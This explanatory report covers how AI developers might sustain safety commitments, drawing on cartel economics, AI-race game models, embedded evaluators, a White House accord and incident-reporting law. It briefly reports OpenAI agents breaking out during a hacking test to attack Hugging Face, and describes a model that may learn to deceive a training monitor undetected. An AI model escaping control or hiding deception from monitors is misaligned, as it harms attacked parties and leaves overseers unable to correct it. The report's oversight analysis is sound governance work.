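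Members of some cartels avoided price wars by talking to one another. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin's *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001) draws on detailed notes from meetings of the Sugar Institute, a trade association of US sugar refiners in the late 1920s and 1930s. The institute standardised how refiners did business, which made secret discounts easier to spot and so helped to raise prices. It did not set prices or output directly.

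Refiners used the meetings to settle what the rules meant in new situations and to explain actions that others might mistake for cheating. They also discussed whether a suspected firm had cheated. Some firms did cheat, but the others usually limited their retaliation. Unlike the automatic price wars in Green and Porter's model, this approach let an accused firm give its side before the others retaliated.

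Such a process might have worked for some of the 2025 disputes over AI safety reports. If developers had set up a forum for interpreting their commitments by then, they could have decided whether Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was exempt and, if not, how long Google had to publish a model card. Instead, each rival had to judge for itself whether Google had broken a rule or found a reasonable exception.

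Later cartels relied more on audits and compensation. In the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels of the 1990s, firms agreed on sales quotas and reported their sales to one another. Some cartels hired an international accounting firm to check the reports. Firms that had sold more than their quota compensated those that had sold less, for example by buying product from them.

Suppose each of five firms has a quota of 20 units. One sells 24 and the others sell 19 each. The first firm can compensate the others by buying one unit from each at the cartel's price. It loses most of what it gained by overselling, and its rivals recover the sales they lost. In a price war, the four firms that kept to the agreement would lose money too. The firm that oversold has a reason to pay if refusing would end an agreement it still values. The public goods experiments with costly punishment also suggested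 that groups do better when members punish sparingly.

AI developers could make up for lapses in ways that benefit the public. A company that published a safety report late might have to pay for more outside testing or give evaluators earlier access to its next model. Developers would have to agree on the penalties in advance, within the limits of antitrust law.

### Would retaliation work for safety reports?

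In the examples above, firms are assumed to earn more when all comply than when all defect. Price cartels are designed to make this so, but AI developers may not earn more when all of them publish safety tests than when none do.

Suppose publishing a report lowers a firm's payoff by 1 and raises its only rival's by *b*. If both publish, each earns *b* − 1, and if neither does, each earns 0. With *b* = 0.3, each firm loses 0.7 when both publish. Threatening to stop is then useless at any discount factor *δ*, because both firms would be better off if both stopped. With *b* = 1.5, each earns 0.5 when both publish, and the threat to stop permanently works if *δ* is at least 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

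A larger group can help here, unlike in a price cartel. If there are five firms and each report is worth 0.3 to every rival, a firm gains 1.2 from reading the other four. It would lose all of that if its rivals responded to a missing report by withholding theirs, so this threat deters withholding if *δ* is at least 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

Nobody has measured how much AI developers gain from one another's safety reports. They can probably learn about new tests and failures, and they may all benefit if the reports make the public trust the industry more. But customers, governments and independent researchers probably get much of the benefit, so they would be worse off if developers retaliated by withholding their own reports. A price war, by contrast, at least gives customers lower prices.

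Developers could retaliate more effectively by withholding something that mainly benefits the offender. For example, members of an industry forum could keep publishing their own reports but stop sharing confidential safety findings with a company that didn't publish. This would work only if the company valued the findings, and it could backfire by leaving the company less able to prevent an accident.

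If one developer breaks a joint pause on training, the others can retaliate by resuming too. This can hurt the first developer commercially, which makes the threat more effective, but carrying it out would bring back the danger that the pause was meant to reduce. Retaliating for a fixed period and then returning to the pause together would at least give the firms a way back to compliance, which the clauses some developers have adopted that depend on competitors' behavior do not.

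### Unequal firms and newcomers

Real firms differ in size, and in the price-cartel model smaller firms are more tempted to cheat. They have more to gain by taking their rivals' customers and less to lose if the cartel collapses. A firm with a market share of *s* complies only if its discount factor *δ* is at least 1 − *s*, which is 0.5 for a firm with half the market and 0.9 for one with a tenth.

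However, the largest firm may have more influence than the others. In the earlier example of five firms, it did not matter which rivals disclosed. If the four smaller firms instead copied the largest, it could end disclosure for everyone by stopping, or revive it by starting again. Consistent disclosure by the largest firm may therefore do more to restore compliance than several smaller firms doing the same, provided that rivals regard it as the one to match.

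In a group of five, the other firms quickly notice when one stops publishing, which makes a trigger strategy easier to sustain. But each firm is a fifth of the group, so one departure may reduce participation below the level that several others require to keep publishing.

New entrants can disrupt an agreement even if all the existing members keep it. Going from five equal firms to six only raises the minimum discount factor needed to sustain a price cartel from 0.8 to 0.83. The larger problem for AI developers is that a newcomer may never have made the promise. Its rivals may see it gain from that and use its advantage as a reason to relax their own safeguards. A cartel can offer a newcomer a share of its profits to join, but a costly safety practice produces no such profits to share.

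### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play companies competing to develop a technology. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in the round. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

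The player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. Only winners and tied players could have a "setback", which would lose them all their points from the race. The risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, for a player who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds, the expected length of a race, would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points at the lowest risk level, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. In the two riskier versions, both players would have been much better off if both had chosen Safe.

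Players still had a strong incentive to make a single unsafe move. Against a rival who always played Safe, choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds would win the whole prize. Even in the riskiest version, this strategy had an expected payoff of 99 points and only a 10% chance of a setback. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time at both higher risk levels.

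Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, and that a separate measure of their willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so the results on how players responded to each other are exploratory.

In the main version of this later analysis, mutual unsafe play tended to continue. The coefficients imply that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after both players had chosen Unsafe as after both had chosen Safe. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after both had chosen Safe would choose it about 70% of the time after both had chosen Unsafe. Even on this estimate, players sometimes returned to Safe without outside help.

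The difference between the two situations almost disappears, however, in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe. Some pairs may have played less safely throughout, which would make unsafe play look self-perpetuating even if one round had little effect on the next. The researchers also warn against reading their estimates as causal. The experiment therefore does not settle whether mutual unsafe play is hard to escape.

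The paper's simulations show how compliance could be restored. At the middle risk level, the most successful strategy in the main simulation started with Unsafe and then copied the rival's last move. Two players using it never return to Safe, because each keeps copying the other. If one of them chose Safe for two consecutive rounds, the other would copy it and both could then stay safe, although the first player would fall half a step behind. In the earlier example of five firms, two rounds of unconditional disclosure had a similar effect.

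Participants could not talk to each other, make binding promises or compensate each other. Only their earnings were at risk in the game, whereas an unsafe AI system could harm people outside the competition.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), also including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds of two-player races, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for the human participants.

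GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost as often as people did. But the rival's previous move accounted for only 7% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of its choices, compared with 48% in the equivalent model for people. A remedy that relies on firms responding to one another's good conduct might therefore look promising or useless depending on which language model stood in for the firms.

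It is also unclear whether language models understand the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Qwen was not one of the seven models in the main comparison, so its results may not apply to them. Telling a model that it was highly willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, also raised its share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points.

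Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with the number of players, and the payoffs also changed with group size. These simulations could help researchers design experiments with people, but they are weak evidence about what companies would do.

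### When two firms can sustain a slower pace

The theory in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, concerns profit-maximising firms. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (paused) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or grows as the firm gets further ahead of safety. Each firm's profit is

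*e*^(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability)

Here *α* measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and *β* how much it loses from its rival's. The outcome depends on *λ*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as it is under the actual risk:

| Risk level | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
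| *λ* between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α* | Either racing or pacing |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Pacing means advancing together as fast as safety progresses. The table covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle range.

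Both firms would prefer that they both pace in this range. Relative to its starting profit, each firm's future profits are worth 0.400 if both pace from the threshold and 0.345 if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing cannot get the higher figure. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a slightly more advanced firm earns 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing alone reduces its profits by only about 1.5%, which is enough to keep both firms racing.

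A trigger strategy can sustain pacing in this model. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever if the other stops. If the risk never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, this works exactly when both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. As in the simpler game, retaliation is permanent, so the firms cannot return to pacing afterwards.

Another strategy in the paper's model does allow firms to recover from a short lapse, but a long one can still be irreversible. The leader pauses while its rival catches up, and both then wait until safety catches up with them. This is worthwhile only if they haven't gone too far past the threshold, because their existing models remain dangerous during the pause while profits stop growing. If the risk stays at 0.9 everywhere above the threshold and the other numbers are unchanged, the formulas imply that two firms that are level will prefer to keep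 racing once they have raced past the threshold for more than about 0.12 units of time. By comparison, a firm that races for a whole unit multiplies its profit about sevenfold if its rival stands still.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Developers often have internal models more advanced than their released ones, so a firm could race for some time before its rival found out. With a constant risk of 0.9, the formulas imply that pacing survives if this delay is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. With a risk of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the delay could be shortened by embedded evaluators, which are outside assessors, such as METR, with employee-like access to a developer's training, testing and deployment.

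The model leaves out several difficulties because it has only two firms, and both know the level of risk and where the safety threshold is. In reality, one developer might believe the risk is 0.4 while another believes it is 0.9. The first would see no reason to pace, even with perfect monitoring. But Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm cares about a disaster only because it would lose its profits. Firms that also cared about harm to other people would be easier to persuade.

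### When media exposure helps

Customers can also punish unsafe developers, if they know which ones are unsafe. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models populations of developers, who make safe or unsafe products, and users, who decide whether to adopt them. Some users adopt everything, some adopt nothing, and others either pay a small amount to follow a reliable media outlet or follow a free one that is right only half the time. Developers and users gradually copy whichever strategies earn more.

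In one version, a developer earns 0.4 from each user who adopts its product and pays 0.2 extra to make the product safe. The reliable outlet is right 90% of the time. It leads its followers to adopt safe products in 90% of cases and unsafe ones in 10%, a difference of 80 percentage points. Safety therefore pays if

(share of users following the reliable outlet) × 0.8 × 0.4 > 0.2

Developers benefit from acting safely only if at least 62.5% of users follow the outlet. If the outlet were right only 70% of the time, developers would not benefit from acting safely even if every user followed it.

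Users also need a reason to follow the outlet. With the study's numbers, the outlet is worth paying for only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Users do better by refusing every product when the share is lower, and by trusting every developer when it is higher. If enough developers are safe at the start, this produces a cycle in which media scrutiny encourages safety, users become complacent, unsafe developers exploit them, and users turn to the media again.

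When 50% of developers were safe at the start, the population went through this cycle. When only 45% were, every developer ended up unsafe and no user adopted anything. In another version, where safety cost 0.1, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixtures, and 38.6% ended the same way. Media exposure may therefore protect a safety practice while it is still fairly common but fail to revive one that has almost disappeared.

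Simulations with 100 users and 50 developers gave more hopeful results. They consistently recovered even when every developer started out unsafe, because individuals occasionally changed strategy at random and others copied the changes that worked. A market with five developers would probably have fewer such changes to learn from.

This model includes harm to the users who chose an unsafe product, but not wider harms to society. Media exposure would probably work less well against an AI system that helped criminals attack other people, because its ordinary users might see no reason to stop using it.

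## Attempts to restore compliance among AI developers since summer 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, AI developers and governments tried several ways to make safety promises more reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Six companies signed an accord at the White House, and three of them began planning a standards body. The attack exposed gaps in the laws on reporting AI incidents, and researchers proposed ways to close them.

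### What an embedded evaluator needs to see

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day. Both promises were voluntary, so a company that broke its promise would damage only its reputation.

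Outside evaluators had usually had much less time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model and received four working days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

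Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants outside evaluators to assess how a model was trained. More time with only the finished model would not be enough, so they would also look at earlier versions, records of the model's behaviour during training, the reward signals it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

For example, suppose a developer's monitor flags 40 attempts at deception during training, and the developer keeps training until the monitor flags none. The model may have stopped deceiving, or it may have learned to deceive in ways the monitor misses. An evaluator who ran the same monitor on the finished model could not tell which had happened. With the earlier versions and the training records, the evaluator could search for attempts the monitor missed and find out how the flagged ones disappeared.

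Anthropic asks for expertise and independence, which means holding no shares in the developer, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic's other two requirements are access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It says embedded evaluators can check whether a developer is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents, but admits that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

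On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove certain details, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some facts about how its models are built. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly.

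According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has three levels of evaluator, and only METR was at the top level. Evaluators in the middle see less than METR but may still publish without permission. Those at the bottom, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Another METR study, published on 5 November, shows why the right to remove evidence matters. Anthropic gave METR sensitive data and interviews with staff so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most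 of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusions and descriptions of what is missing, but mostly have to trust its judgement.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. This concern is reasonable, but a company could use the same argument to hide almost anything about its research. McCandlish also said the study was separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, whereas its agreement with the embedded team limits redactions to narrower categories. The embedded team's reports should therefore be a better test of the commitment.

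METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Developers have usually judged for themselves whether they had crossed a threshold, so a published second opinion is a real change, although METR has no power to make Anthropic act on it.

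### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI took about two months to name its evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

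Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

The published terms differ considerably from those at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
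| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must join in before others have substantive talks | Not set out in Transluce's terms |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Narrow categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

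Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. If an OpenAI employee tells the team something important, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. They may also report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule on publication protects OpenAI from false rumours, but an employee who knows about a broken promise may be the only available source.

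Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved and which it refused. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish results on internal-only models.

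Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance.

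By early December, OpenAI had started a useful pilot but had not kept Altman's September promise. It may still do so, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. However, OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which call for an outside evaluator but not for one with an employee's access. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. A company can claim compliance this way, by citing only the weaker of two promises.

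### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators. Chemical manufacturers appear to have done the same in an audit programme that brought no detectable average improvement in emissions or accidents. The evaluators' funding varies more. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. METR planned to use its own funding for its work at Anthropic. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

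More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September stating that independent evaluators should, at a minimum, not belong to AI developers, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture may not meet the second condition, because it also works with Anthropic to promote the company's tools to businesses.

METR has other, weaker ties to AI companies. It says it takes no money from them, but has disclosed that it gets free use of their products and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with their employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence from Anthropic. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, because the people who understand the newest models have often worked with those who build them.

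A pooled fund would remove one source of pressure on evaluators, but they would still depend on developers for access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Evaluators can at least publish the terms they accept. Their disclosures made it much easier for outsiders to tell how OpenAI's pilot differed from its pledge.

### The White House accord and its dates

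On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will also assess it, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

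The agreement is not legally binding, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the agreement contains no penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies. Kumari's *US AI accord* explains that there is also no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Two companies could therefore truthfully report successful audits after very different amounts of checking.

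The accord also had no deadlines at first. On 3 December administration officials met the signatories, with SpaceX representing its AI business xAI, and announced some. CNA (2026) reported these:

| Date | Step | How firmly the companies promised it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Agreed |
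| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

"Agreed" comes from the news report, and the other two words come from the White House statement. The difference between agreeing and committing probably doesn't matter, but an aim is clearly weaker than either. The companies made their weakest promise about the board review, in which named directors would have to consider whether their company had kept its promises.

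The first deadline is only for hiring an auditor, so a company could meet all four dates without any outsider having reported on its controls. It could also set low minimum standards, since they are internal. Even so, these dates improve on the 2023 commitments, which set no deadline for safety reports. By mid-January, each company should be able to name its auditor to anyone who asks.

Anthropic and OpenAI can already name evaluators, so the December deadline should matter more for the other four. Google and Meta have some experience with external evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanked both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, for more direct access to non-public information than in previous external evaluations. That exercise came before the Hugging Face attack, so the summer's incidents did not cause every improvement in outside access.

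### Plans for a standards body

If the companies can't agree on what an audit should cover, a standards body might decide for them. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed one in July 2026 that would test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. OpenAI later confirmed that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

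*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the companies wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that they planned to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The comparison with FINRA is weak if a voluntary body for AI developers has no government backing. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a broker's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA. An AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its models, and a developer that disliked the rules could refuse to join.

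Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, criticized the planned body and accused the leading US companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few large companies choosing them. Senator Bernie Sanders, another critic, thought voluntary standards were too weak and called for binding international rules.

### What antitrust law allows

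Gomez's accusation has legal implications under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

A common method for testing models, or a shared template for safety reports, would usually fall into the second group and should be fairly safe. Congress made this easier in 2004 with a law that protects standards bodies from some antitrust damages if their process is open and balanced and includes a right of appeal. The law does not protect the companies taking part. Three developers writing rules in private for everyone else might not qualify as a standards body under the law.

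An agreement to slow down is much riskier. If rivals agreed to delay new models or limit the computing power they use for training, a court could see this as a limit on output. A safety motive might not be a valid defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already chosen competition and an industry could not overrule it. No court has yet decided a case about an AI safety pause, so the risk is uncertain.

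Agreements about safety can also make products worse. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers could face similar trouble if they agreed not to exceed a common minimum. Leaving each company free to exceed the minimum avoids this problem.

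Each developer can still decide to pause, publish its tests or admit evaluators, as long as it really decides independently. US law also generally lets competitors jointly ask the government for stricter rules. If Congress then required a slower pace, companies could comply without a private agreement.

### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, already requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must do so within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers that fail to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

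Officials nevertheless said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The likely explanation is the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers four situations:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury
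- harm results from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

There is no sign that the attack killed or injured anyone or caused a billion dollars in damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth is more debatable. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test of their hacking skills, and officials may have thought that the agents had not deceived OpenAI or that the attack did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

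OpenAI did notify the European authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Those that don't can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But GovAI notes that the rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

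A developer can still face costly lawsuits over an incident that nobody has to report. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his claim that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI also faces a class action over the attack under a California computer fraud law, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. These cases could cost OpenAI far more than any breach of the accord.

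### GovAI's seven repairs

GovAI recommends extending reporting duties to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, testing or use inside the company. Both changes would require companies to report cases like the Hugging Face attack before one kills somebody. They would also produce many more reports, so officials would need enough staff to identify the serious ones.

Two other recommendations address slow detection by requiring developers to keep specified data and by creating more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever was running it. Better tracing might have helped OpenAI discover its role in the Hugging Face attack sooner, which a reporting deadline could not have done.

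GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Under the present rules, a developer can report an incident correctly and then let it happen again. GovAI's proposal would require developers to plan how to fix the failures, and regulators would check that they had fixed them and share the lessons with other companies.

The remaining proposal is to test "safe harbour" arrangements, which spare companies some of the consequences if they report early and candidly. US airlines' reporting programmes for pilots similarly offer leniency in exchange for information. Bonta's lawsuit shows why developers might want this protection. Developers who expect prosecutors to use their incident records against them have a reason to keep fewer. But a safe harbour that covered the original harm as well as the report would let a careless developer avoid responsibility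 by confessing quickly, so its limits would need careful drafting.

### Can a legal minimum support voluntary practice?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, states that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks inspired by California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, April 2026). It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A company that operates in both states will probably prepare for the shorter deadline.

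According to Ziosi and colleagues, these laws let developers design their own safety practices because developers know the most about their models, but require them to disclose the evidence so that public bodies can check it. The report says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Two contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, though its criticism of the current rules is unflattering to developers.

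A legal minimum can support voluntary practice because it requires rivals to publish too, which reduces the disadvantage of going first. In the earlier example, each of five firms discloses only if three rivals do. A law that reliably made any four disclose would lead the fifth to disclose voluntarily.

The law may also displace voluntary practice if companies come to treat the legal minimum as all they owe. Parents at day-care centres in Haifa came late more often once they were fined for it, and a developer might similarly decide that it need not disclose incidents below the legal threshold. California's threshold is so high that almost everything that went wrong in 2026 would then go unreported. Some voluntary reporting has continued so far. OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack although California did not require one, but it was under intense public scrutiny and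 might not have done the same for a less famous incident.

Laws could also make embedded evaluators compulsory. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would require leading developers to have them, and that OpenAI supports it. Under such a law, OpenAI could admit evaluators knowing that its rivals had to do the same. According to the accord, turning its steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops. But Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked in the autumn, so such a law is unlikely soon.

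### Are these steps working?

Embedded evaluation has progressed furthest. Amodei made a promise that was burdensome for Anthropic, and OpenAI responded with its own. This is the opposite of how conditional clauses work, which let developers drop a safeguard when a rival does. Within about two months, both companies had named their evaluators. By then METR had also published a disagreement with Anthropic over a safety threshold, although in a separate project. Companies would have had little reason to allow such a publication if their pledges were entirely empty.

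The accord is more like the 2023 commitments, which companies also made at the White House with no penalty for breaking them. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep those commitments for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nobody had withdrawn the pledges, but companies had become less willing to defend them once the president who had asked for them was leaving. The new accord could lose support in the same way if the White House loses interest.

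In one respect the accord is weaker than the 2024 Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks were too high. The accord says companies will fix the problems they find, but not that they will hold back a model in the meantime, and the embedded evaluators can't require them to. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She wanted a duty to fix the problems testers find, and a way to tell people outside the company when a model fails a safety check.

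The access METR has gained is valuable because evaluators probably have to see inside a company before anyone can enforce a promise to pause. But developers weakened their pause pledges because they did not want to stop while competitors carried on, and better access for evaluators does little to change that unless it also shows each company that its rivals have stopped.
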